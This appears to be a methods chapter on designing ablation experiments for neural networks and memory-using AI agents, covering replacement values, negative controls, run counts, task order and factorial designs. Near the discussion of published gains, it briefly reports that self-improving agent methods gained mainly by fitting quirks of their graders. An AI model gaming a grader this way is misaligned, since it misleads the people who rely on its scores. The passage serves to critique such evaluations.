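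Inputs unlike any in training need closer examination because the standard ways of switching off a channel inside a network differ in how unusual their replacement values are.

### Three ways to silence a broadcast

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model whose modules can communicate only through one shared broadcast. They wanted to test an idea from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes that use it. The model clears the broadcast after each token, so the broadcast lasts for far less time than a file of notes. But because it is the only channel between the modules, researchers can calculate how much information an ablation removes.

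The model answers questions about invented worlds, each with four people, four objects and four places. One module reads only the records of who holds which object, and another reads only the records of where each person is. "Where is the football?" requires both kinds of record, so one module has to send information to the other. "Where is Jeff?" requires only the records of where each person is.

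Four fully trained models answered 98% of the two-record questions correctly. When He and Wu replaced every broadcast with zeros, accuracy on these questions fell to between 21% and 27%. Accuracy on one-record questions fell by at most 2.3 points, so the zeros had not damaged the modules in general.

They then compared three replacements for the broadcast on four models with less training. Zero ablation inserts zeros. Mean ablation inserts the average broadcast from other worlds for the same type of question. Resample ablation inserts the broadcast from one other world, picked at random. The table shows how many of 512 two-record questions the models answered correctly. The "ideal guess" column gives the expected score of the best possible predictor that has the question and the answering module's own records but no broadcast.

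| Model | Broadcast on | Ideal guess without it | Zeros | Average broadcast | Another world's broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 332 | 271 | 117 | 115 | 114 |
| A2 | 332 | 271 | 120 | 120 | 108 |
| B1 | 360 | 238 | 129 | 131 | 120 |
| B2 | 404 | 238 | 140 | 118 | 114 |

The ablated models scored between 98 and 163 answers below an ideal guesser. In model A1, zeroing the broadcast reduced the number of correct answers by 215, while an ideal guesser would have scored only 61 below the intact model. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most of the drop came from something other than lost information. The answering module still had its own records but did not make the best use of them. He and Wu conclude that the models had come to depend on the broadcast more than their architecture required.

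However, the ideal guess may be an unfair standard. Blind guessing among the four possible answers would get 128 of 512 right, and the ablated models got between 108 and 140. The ideal predictor does better apparently because each family of test worlds uses only three arrangements of who holds what, which makes some answers more likely than others. The models were tested on families they had not trained on, so they had no apparent way to learn those odds. If so, much of the shortfall reflects odds the models never learned, and we would expect a model that had lost only the information to score at chance.

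Another model in the same paper gives clearer evidence that zeros can themselves cause errors. In this model, a single module reads all the records, so it doesn't need the broadcast. The two trained copies answered every question correctly with the channel intact. Replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed none of 2,048 outputs, but replacing it with zeros made 31 answers wrong, about 1.5%. The content of the broadcast evidently didn't matter, so the errors must come from losing something that all normal broadcasts share. An experimenter who ran only the zero ablation would have mistaken these errors for evidence that the channel made a small contribution.

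In the four models in the table, by contrast, the three replacements caused similar drops. This is good evidence that the zeros didn't cause most of their drop by being unusual inputs. If they had, a real broadcast from another world should have caused a much smaller drop.

Resampling has a different side effect. On one-record questions, replacing the broadcast with zeros or averages changed the number of correct answers by between −14 and +17, while replacing it with another world's broadcast reduced the number by between 8 and 76. The answering module already had every fact it needed, so the wrong broadcast must have caused errors. Resampling therefore combines the loss of the right message with the harm from a wrong one. Every replacement has side effects, so it is worth running at least two whose side effects differ.

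#### What a clean ablation leaves open

Even a perfect ablation wouldn't show what the broadcast contained. The sending module might transmit the name of the football's holder, which the receiving module then looks up, or it might work out the final answer itself and transmit that. The model fails without the broadcast in both cases.

He and Wu separate the two by transplanting a message. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another world, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They take the message about who has the football from the other world and insert it into the first. A receiver that ignores the message outputs "room", one that passes on a finished answer outputs "kitchen", and one that looks up Bill in its own records outputs "hospital". In the four fully trained models, 97.2% of answers were of the "hospital" type, compared with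 0.4% without the transplant.

The test was also correct in all 4,096 cases on networks built to behave in one way or the other. Two further models had the same architecture and differed only in their training data. Both failed when the broadcast was off. After the transplant, one model passed on the finished answer from the other world in 511 of 512 cases, and the second model looked up the person in all 512.

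Transplants can also reveal that a model uses a channel even when a second channel can make up for its loss. He and Wu gave two models an extra route between the modules and trained them with the broadcast set to zero half the time. Zeroing the broadcast then reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. Transplanted messages still moved 76 and 134 answers to the "hospital" type, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size, so the models were using the broadcast even though the small effect of zeroing it would normally suggest that they hardly did.

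These are tiny models (6.9 million parameters) in a world designed for the purpose. He and Wu also tried the transplant at one known point in an ordinary language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The effect there was clear but much less tidy, with the number of "hospital" answers rising from 12 to 71 of 128.

### Checking that the channel was on, and then off

An ablation of a channel that never worked will find no effect, and the experimenter may conclude that the system doesn't need to learn. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, describe such a channel in their own memory software for AI agents. The software can search an agent's memory in several ways, and a learning component was supposed to discover which mixture of methods works best. It kept two numbers, α and β, for each mixture. After each use it received a reward r between 0 and 1 and updated them:

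α ← α + r

β ← β + (1 − r)

The estimated quality of a mixture is α/(α + β). The component draws a random number for each mixture from a distribution with that average, then chooses the mixture with the highest number. The distribution narrows as α and β grow, so the component explores less as evidence accumulates.

The researchers examined 459 such estimates after 5,657 uses. In every one, α and β had grown by the same amount, so the estimated quality was still exactly 0.5, its starting value, and the component had never learned to favor one option over another. The usage counts had still risen, and the software had reported no errors.

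One cause Bhardwaj and colleagues found was the way the software handled session identifiers. It filed each memory search under an identifier, and a later step matched the search with evidence of whether the agent had used the results. That step correctly ignored placeholder identifiers, but the searches had been filed under placeholders. Each rule was sensible, but together they kept any evidence from reaching the learner. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the historical record this defect explains, because another part of the reward path had also been switched off.

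When no evidence arrived, the software recorded a neutral reward of 0.5, which adds weight to the learner's estimate that every mixture is average. Starting from α = β = 1, a first reward of 1 raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.667. After 200 neutral rewards, the same reward raises it only to 0.5025.

The component also chose some mixtures more often than others. Mixtures with few uses have wide distributions, so they produce the highest draw more often. For example, three mixtures with α = β = 1, 10 and 100 would be chosen 45%, 29% and 26% of the time, respectively. An experimenter who reset this component might therefore see the agent's behaviour change and wrongly conclude that the component had been learning.

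The remedy is to check whether the stored state has changed in a way that could matter, instead of relying on activity counters. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote an automatic check that compares each estimate with its starting value, and they list several ways it can mislead. For example, evenly balanced rewards look the same as no rewards, and a single estimate that has moved will hide 164 that haven't.

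They also tested their repair with three arms of 120 searches each. With the faulty identifiers, no estimate moved. With correct identifiers and a simulated agent that used what it found, all 82 mixtures that were involved moved. In the third arm, the identifiers were correct but the agent worked on something unrelated, to check that the learner didn't respond without evidence. Again, nothing moved. These results show that the repaired channel can carry a signal, but not that it does in practice. In the researchers' own installation, all 165 estimates were still at their starting value after the repair. Their data on past use also come from their own machines, so outsiders can't check them.

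#### Whether the switch did what its label says

The other half of the check is confirming that the channel is off, or as far off as the experimenter intended. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) shows how far an intervention can depart from its nominal strength. In its simulated mining settlement, saboteurs weaken the tunnels at night and an automated tribunal later decides why a tunnel collapsed. Examiners look closely for tool marks only if the collapse came as a surprise. One rule records the earlier reading that an alarm replaced, so that the tribunal can recognise a sudden alarm.

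The researchers made this record available with probability 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. False accusations jumped from 4 in 102 verdicts at the two highest settings to 39 at the other three, because the tribunal classed 35 alarms as sudden at each of those two settings and none at the others. In practice the experiment had only two settings, fully on and fully off, and the researchers attribute the position of the jump to how they generated their random draws. Someone who tested only the 75% setting and looked only at the verdicts would have concluded that the tribunal tolerates a partial loss of records.

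The records had stopped working, but none of the general indicators revealed this. The tribunal reached as many verdicts as before and left the same 28 cases unexplained, and one indicator of whether its verdicts rested on sufficient grounds even improved. The failure was visible only in the count of sudden alarms, which was taken at the mechanism itself.

The code that performs an ablation can have effects of its own, so it needs a test in which it should do nothing. For their experiments with graded settings, Marsden and colleagues required the new switches to reproduce the normal system's behaviour exactly at their neutral settings. He and Wu replaced a message with itself, and in another test replaced a message that no module would ever read. Neither changed any output. But when they transplanted a message from a world with the same facts listed in a different order, between 13 and 32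 of 128 outputs changed. They traced this to a module sensitive to the order of its records. Part of a transplant's effect can therefore come from differences unrelated to the facts, and a replacement with equivalent content measures that part.

### Tasks that should not change

If an ablation affects only one channel, tasks that don't depend on that channel should be unaffected. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this systematically in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*. Their simulated robot keeps several kinds of record during an episode, such as which container hides an object, how many times it has repeated a movement, and which route a demonstration followed. It clears them all before the next episode. Different tasks in the 16-task test set need different records.

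The researchers ran ten ablations, each on all 16 tasks with 50 episodes per task. They compared each of an ablation's 800 episodes with a full-system episode that had the same task and starting conditions. Before adding up the results, they listed the tasks each ablation should affect, based on the code and on what the full system had done. The other tasks served as negative controls, where the ablation should change nothing.

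| What the researchers removed | Change on tasks that read it | Change on tasks that kept it but never read it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the route | −68.0 points | −0.7 points |
| Count of repetitions | −62.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Record of objects in the demonstration | −44.7 points | 0.0 points |

The full system also kept these records on the tasks in the right-hand column. If removing the records had saved time or disturbed some shared part of the robot's software, success should have changed on those tasks too. The contrast between the columns makes it very likely that the large losses come from the missing records.

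Results on a negative control can vary even when the removed part has no effect, so researchers need an estimate of that variation. Zhang and colleagues ran two versions of their system that should have behaved identically. The outcome differed in about 286 of 2,400 episodes (11.9%), although average success changed by only 0.42 points. In the ten ablations, changes on tasks where the removed part was inactive ranged from roughly −3.4 to +0.9 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat differences of a few points as noise unless they appear on the tasks where the mechanism predicts them.

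By this standard, one of their results is weaker than it looks. When they let a language model decide at every step whether to consult the records, success fell by 17.2 points on tasks with something to retrieve and by 3.0 points on the rest. They suggest that the model brought in irrelevant records. That explanation fits the 17.2-point drop, but the 3.0-point drop is within the range they found for parts that weren't active at all.

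The controls can also miss damage. The robot always failed one of the 16 tasks and succeeded at another only 4% of the time, and a score near zero can't fall far enough to reveal damage. The most useful negative controls are tasks with middling scores that place the same general demands on the system as the affected tasks. Each ablation also used only one random seed, so the comparison relies on how large the effects were and which tasks they appeared in, not on repeated runs.

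For the support agent, suitable controls would be tickets about problems that no stored note covers. If switching off the notes lowers success on those tickets too, the ablation has probably changed something besides the information in the notes.

### When several parts have to go together

Sometimes an experimenter can't remove one part without removing others, because the program runs them as a unit. The inhabitants of the simulated settlement are programs that store what they observe as beliefs and act on those beliefs. A gate decides which observations become lasting beliefs. In a second set of experiments, Marsden and colleagues removed the gate in three runs and compared them with three runs of the full system.

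Without the gate, the average number of stored beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021, and the number of successful actions in a simulated week fell from 16.7 to 5.7. The ranges of successful actions didn't overlap (16 to 18 with the gate, 5 to 7 without it), so chance is unlikely to explain the drop, even with so few runs. The inhabitants also stopped forming beliefs about the work they had done themselves.

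Removing the gate took away three things: the preference for new information, the limit on how much an inhabitant could take in, and the normal procedure for admitting a belief. The collapse therefore doesn't show that agents need a filter for novelty. It may have come entirely from the volume of beliefs, in which case a crude limit on storage would have prevented it without any judgement of novelty. Marsden and colleagues claim only that letting every observation become a lasting belief made these agents much less capable, and they don't attribute the collapse to any one of the three parts.

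The same limit applies to any ablation that removes an agent's notes, search and summarising calls together. Separating the effects of the parts takes further arms, starting with one that tests the simplest explanation. In the settlement, that arm would have no judgement of novelty but would have a cap of about 800 beliefs. If the agents recovered, the preference for new information would have had little to do with the collapse.

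## How many runs, which task orders and which combinations

Each additional arm needs its own runs. Three runs per version were enough in the simulated settlement because the two versions' counts of successful actions did not overlap. But most memory effects are only a few points, and two runs of the same learning agent can easily differ by that much.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can save a lesson from one lucky answer and keep reusing it. The agent had to check whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a local university within an hour. The map website's directions did not load, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, multiplied it by 1.3 and guessed a speed. The answer was right, and the agent saved this method as a lesson. Whether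 the agent learns this lesson in a given run is partly chance, and the earlier it does, the more often it retrieves the lesson later.

The 109 map tasks in such a run are therefore not 109 independent tests of the memory. Suppose half of all runs pick up a bad lesson early, and it lowers their scores by 10 points. An experimenter with a single live run will get a score 10 points higher or lower than a run of the other kind would give. Adding more tasks at the end doesn't help, because the system uses the same notes for all of them. Only new runs, each started from the initial state, can show how much the outcome depends on luck.

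Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, split the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of one score = σ² + τ²

σ is the evaluation noise, the standard deviation when the same finished memory takes the same test repeatedly. τ is the standard deviation between runs in the true quality of the memories they produce. With R runs and M tests of each run's frozen memory, the average score has a variance of τ²/R + σ²/(RM). The table shows three ways to spend 16 tests if τ is 3 points and σ is 2.

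| Design | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 run, tested 16 times | 3.0 points |
| 4 runs, each tested 4 times | 1.6 points |
| 16 runs, each tested once | 0.9 points |

A company that wants to know whether its existing file of notes helps needs only the first design, because its question doesn't involve τ. Someone who claims that an update rule works needs many runs, because the rule will produce a different file each time.

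Zeng and colleagues tested seven methods that improve an agent's prompts, skills, memory or code, and τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. For ReasoningBank, the memory method whose notes appeared to matter little when punctuation replaced them, τ was at most 0.6 points on spreadsheet tasks but 3.6 points on household tasks with a small model. In two of the other methods, all runs began from the same state, but the standard deviation between runs grew to between 2 and 5 points by the last round. A short pilot is the only way to find out how large τ is in a given experiment.

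An agent without memory has no τ, but its scores still vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, because the software that serves the models isn't fully deterministic. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

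### Two memory methods, three runs each

Ye and colleagues re-evaluated Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. Agent Workflow Memory summarises each successful attempt as a reusable workflow and puts every workflow in the prompt. ReasoningBank also learns from failures and retrieves only the most relevant lessons. The tests were WebArena (812 tasks on working copies of websites), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also require looking at images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). The main experiments used GPT-5-mini. The model that wrote the memories was given the true outcome of each attempt, whereas earlier work relied on another model's judgement.

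Each agent made three full runs. The benchmarks divide into 12 domains, such as shopping and maps, which gives 24 comparisons between a memory method and the agent without memory. The standard deviation across runs was larger with memory in 17 of the 24.

The pattern makes sense, but three runs are very few for measuring a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, one standard deviation has to be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Only one of the 24 comparisons meets that threshold, and about one would by chance. The comparisons also aren't independent, since both methods share the same baseline runs. In one SCUBA domain, the baseline happened to vary by only 0.3 points, which made both methods look extremely unstable by comparison.

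With three more runs on WebArena, ReasoningBank's results still varied more than the baseline's in five of six domains. The evidence was weaker with two other models. Over two task orders, memory increased the spread in 7 of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is safer to conclude that runs with memory vary a lot than that memory always makes them vary more.

ReasoningBank raised success on WebArena slightly, from 54.8% to 56.3%, while Agent Workflow Memory lowered it to 54.1%. A Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, gave p = 0.23 for ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain. If the memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur in about 23% of such experiments. With six runs per arm, the gain was 1.4 points and p was 0.07.

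ReasoningBank reported a much larger gain, from 46.7% to 53.9%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 684 of the tasks. The newer agent reaches 55.3% on the same number of tasks without any memory. Ye and colleagues conclude that these methods help less when the agent is already strong. That may be part of the reason, but in their own test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent started at only 49.0% and gained just 2.0 points.

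The larger study supports the same conclusion. Zeng and colleagues ran ReasoningBank 8 or 16 times with each of six models on spreadsheet tasks, and its average score ranged from 0.8 points below the unmodified agent's to 1.5 points above it.

### The order of the tasks

Most of these WebArena results come from running the tasks in the benchmark's own order, which goes from easy to hard. In two of the three task sets that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory solved around 75% of the first tasks but fewer than 40% once the task number passed 150. The benchmark's builders may have written the easy tasks first. This order acts as a curriculum for a learning agent, which has many successes to learn from before it reaches the hard tasks.

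The researchers then shuffled the tasks in two ways and made three runs with each order.

| Agent and benchmark | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory, WebArena | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank, WebArena | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, VisualWebArena | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| ReasoningBank, VisualWebArena | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

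The agent without memory scored 54.8% on WebArena and 54.9% on VisualWebArena. Relative to that baseline, shuffling the tasks turned ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena into an average loss of 4.5 points. The loss did not occur on VisualWebArena, where ReasoningBank did slightly better after shuffling. On WebArena with the first shuffle, GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points below its baseline and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.0 point below its own.

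The drop on WebArena is too large to be noise between runs, but its cause is less certain. Task order should make no difference to an agent without memory if the websites are reset before each task. If changes from earlier tasks persist, order could affect even that agent's scores. Ye and colleagues report a single set of baseline scores, which isn't enough to rule this out. Running the baseline in each order would test for this. Running the tasks from hard to easy would test the curriculum explanation more directly than shuffling does.

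Bad notes seem to be part of the problem. The agent often saved advice to use a programming interface, which its browser-only environment did not allow. When the researchers told the note-writing model about such limits and gave it the grading criteria and error messages, ReasoningBank's score rose by 2.9 points on the first shuffle and 1.1 on the second, but both scores were still below the baseline.

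An experimenter who wants a result that holds for tasks in any order should draw a new random order for each run, because three runs in the same order give little evidence about other orders. Shuffling doesn't suit the support agent, though, because its tickets arrive in sequence, and a random order would mix complaints about a new product with tickets from before its launch. It would be better to keep the real sequence and start each run at a different date.

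### Calculating the number of runs

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, Δ, and on the standard deviations of the two arms, s₁ and s₂. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ, the usual approximation is

runs per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / Δ²

On WebArena's GitLab domain, which has 180 tasks on a code-hosting website, Ye and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.98 points without memory and 3.34 with ReasoningBank. With that much variation, an experimenter would need 7.84 × (3.92 + 11.16) / 2.25, or about 53 runs per arm, to detect a difference of 1.5 points.

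Even that is probably too few. The best and worst of the three baseline runs were 4.44 points apart, so their standard deviation must be at least 2.22 under the usual sample formula, which divides by n − 1. The reported value is lower, so the reported figures must divide by n. Dividing by n − 1 instead raises the number of runs needed to about 79, or about 43 using the six-run data. A standard deviation from three runs is also a very rough estimate, and could plausibly be about 50% too large or several times too small.

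The gain was 1.5 points on all 812 tasks and 5.4 points on GitLab alone. About seven runs per arm should be enough to detect the GitLab gain. For the gain on all tasks, the two p-values imply that roughly a dozen runs per arm would be enough, since good and bad luck in different domains partly cancel. At about $25 a run, 24 runs would cost around $600. For agents without memory on 500 coding tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues arrive at about 9 runs per agent for a gain of 2 points and 36 for a gain of 1, since halving the difference always quadruples the runs needed.

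Few published comparisons use nearly enough runs. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on self-improving agents, in which the proposed method beat its best competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Only six of the results averaged more than one run of the method. Detecting a 3.4-point difference would take about 5 runs per method on their spreadsheet tasks and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

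A large gain avoids this problem, but it may come from a quirk of the grading, which more runs would not reveal. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, adding one well-chosen sentence to the original agent's instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically suited a quirk such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

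### What pairing can save

If both arms share some of their luck, comparing them pair by pair removes the shared part. With a correlation of ρ between paired runs, the variance of a difference is

s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

For the corrected GitLab figures, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the requirement from 79 runs per arm to 45 pairs.

The correlation has to come from something that affects both arms. Giving a live agent and an agent without memory the same task order may not reduce the number of runs needed, because the order affects only the live agent. Using the same order is much more useful for comparing two kinds of memory. Hu and colleagues, whose replayed searches needed few resources, used 50 question orders and compared the arms within each one.

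Using the same random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, in both arms only partly removes chance differences between them. Once two prompts differ, the same random numbers lead to different words, and hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature 0. When both arms train a small network, a shared seed at least gives them the same initial weights.

The best pairing for a test of continued updating is to copy the agent at the midpoint of a run and freeze one copy. Suppose that, in each arm, the notes from the first half of a run contribute a variance of 9 to the later score, and everything afterwards contributes 4. With separate runs, the difference between live and frozen arms has a variance of 26, and detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 23 runs per arm. With copies, both arms have the same early notes, so the variance falls to 8. About seven pairs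 are then enough, or nine with the usual allowance for small samples. The experimenter also runs each pair's first half only once.

### When the test finds no difference

With three runs per arm, the 95% interval for the effect of ReasoningBank's memory is roughly −1.5 to 4.5 points, so the memory could be slightly harmful or quite valuable. The p-value of 0.23 therefore does not show that the memory is useless. A study that is too small will usually appear to show that a channel doesn't matter, even when it does.

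An experimenter can use an equivalence test to support a claim of no difference. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The test assumes that the true difference is at least this large, in one direction or the other, unless the data rule that out. In the common version, the arms count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

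The six-run comparison gives a 90% interval of about 0.1 to 2.7 points for ReasoningBank's gain. With a margin of 3 points, the two agents count as equivalent. With a margin of 2, the result is inconclusive. The experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a wide enough margin makes almost anything equivalent. A narrow margin requires many runs. On GitLab, a margin of 1.5 points would need about 86 runs per arm, even if the true difference were zero.

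Equivalence also applies only to the outcome the experimenter measured. In one robot experiment in *Beyond Success Rate*, an intervention on the memory changed the outcome of 16% of episodes but changed the success rate by only 3.6 points, which might pass as equivalent with a margin of 5 points.

### Testing channels in combination

Removing channels one at a time can miss much of their effect. The support agent that turned to its old files when it lost its notes solved 60% of tickets with both, 58% without the notes, 59% without the files and 45% with neither. The notes therefore add 2 percentage points when the agent has the files and 14 when it doesn't, an interaction of −12 points.

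A factorial design tests every combination of channels being on or off. With two channels, the notes and the files, there are four cells. At 12 runs per cell, 24 of the 48 runs have the notes on and 24 have them off, and the same split holds for the files, so each run provides evidence about both channels.

*ChangeT3* (Niranjan, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to a network that compares two overhead images of the same place and marks the buildings that have changed. The network's layers have two sets of fast weights. The global set can bring information from the whole image to any point, and the local set works on small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained four networks from scratch and switched updates off by setting their step size to zero, so every network kept both sets of weights. The scores are F1, which penalises both missed changes and false alarms.

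| | No local updates | Local updates |
|---|---|---|
| No global updates | 78.73 | 80.80 |
| Global updates | 80.18 | 81.64 |

On their own, the global updates add 1.45 points and the local ones add 2.07. Together they add 2.91, which is 0.61 less than the sum, so their effects seem to overlap slightly.

But each cell is a single training run with the same seed, and the interaction combines the noise of all four cells. If each cell had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the interaction's standard deviation would be 1.0, which is larger than the measured overlap. Three runs of the full network had a standard deviation of 0.90. Niranjan and colleagues acknowledge that the single runs can't separate the two kinds of update.

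The researchers trained the networks with both updates and with neither on two more seeds. The averages were 80.61 and 78.63, a gap they describe as well outside either spread. A Welch test gives a p-value of about 0.06, because the spreads are so uncertain with only three runs. The researchers also picked each network's best checkpoint by its score on the test images, which can favour whichever network fluctuates more. They call their evidence correlational, which is more cautious than necessary because they switched the updates off.

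With three channels, a full factorial design has eight combinations, and researchers often leave some out. *Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?* tests a controller that learns how an agent should search its memory, write to it and manage what is stored. The six conditions are no memory, a memory with fixed settings, one that adapts all three operations, and three single-operation ablations. Each condition has ten runs of 979 tasks, with programming problems first and mathematics second. On the programming problems, accuracy was 39% without memory and between 54% and 61% with it. Adapting how the agent manages what is stored gave the largest gain over fixed settings. After the switch to mathematics, the model's existing ability mattered most, and accuracy soon converged across all conditions.

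Ten runs per condition is unusually good, but the design covers only five of the eight on-off combinations, omitting the three in which two operations adapt. Suppose, in a design like this, that adapting each operation alone adds 1, 2 and 4 points, and adapting all three together adds 5. The separate gains sum to 7, so the effects overlap by 2 points, but without the missing combinations we can't tell which operations overlap. A gain that needs exactly two of the operations would also be hard to trace.

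Testing every combination can be practical if each run takes little compute. Yuan, Su and Yao, in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, crossed three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them. Average accuracy on questions about long conversations ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the search method. Each average covers all three ways of writing, so the difference doesn't depend on one lucky combination. If nine combinations are too many, an experimenter with two channels should at least test all four combinations of on and off before calling either channel unnecessary.

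### Deciding in advance what would count

Pre-registration matters more when there are several arms, orders and outcomes to choose from. In *Memory as Infrastructure*, Helwig (2026) registered the rules for an ablation before running it. The system studied is the memory of a coding agent that has worked on one large project for eight months. When someone asks the agent to build something, the memory can insert a warning that the project already contains it.

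In the main test, Helwig switches the warnings off for 14 days but keeps the search and the relevance checks running. The system logs every warning it would have given. Without this log, if nothing went wrong during the test, it would be unclear whether the agent didn't need the warnings or there was nothing to warn about.

The outcome is the number of times the agent starts to rebuild something that exists after the system has suppressed a relevant warning. Helwig and the agent score these cases separately, without seeing each other's scores. The comparison is with the previous 14 days, and there are three possible verdicts:

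- The warnings help if at least two such cases occur with warnings off and fewer occurred with them on, at a similar level of activity.
- They don't help on this measure if no case occurs despite at least five suppressed warnings.
- Any other result is inconclusive.

The third rule prevents a quiet fortnight from counting as evidence that the warnings are unnecessary. It may well be the one that applies, because the system inserted only three warnings in an earlier ten-day period, and it now skips the automatic messages that prompted two of them. At that rate, 14 days would produce one or two suppressed warnings. But the project was only about a sixth as active as usual during that period, so a busier fortnight might reach five.

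The thresholds are also lenient. If the warnings had no effect and each fortnight averaged one case of rebuilding, there would be about a one-in-five chance of wrongly concluding that they help. If the agent rebuilt something after 30% of suppressed warnings, there would still be about a 17% chance of seeing no rebuilding after five of them.

Registration doesn't make a comparison fair either. Tu registered a success threshold for a robot model without memory but based it on the results of a teacher with memory, and later acknowledged the mismatch. Helwig's plan compares one fortnight with the fortnight before it, so each arm has a single run, and the project, the model and the user may all change between them. Because the test blocks only the warnings while the memory continues to fill, Helwig could flip a coin every fortnight to decide whether the warnings are on, then compare the two sets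 of fortnights after a year.
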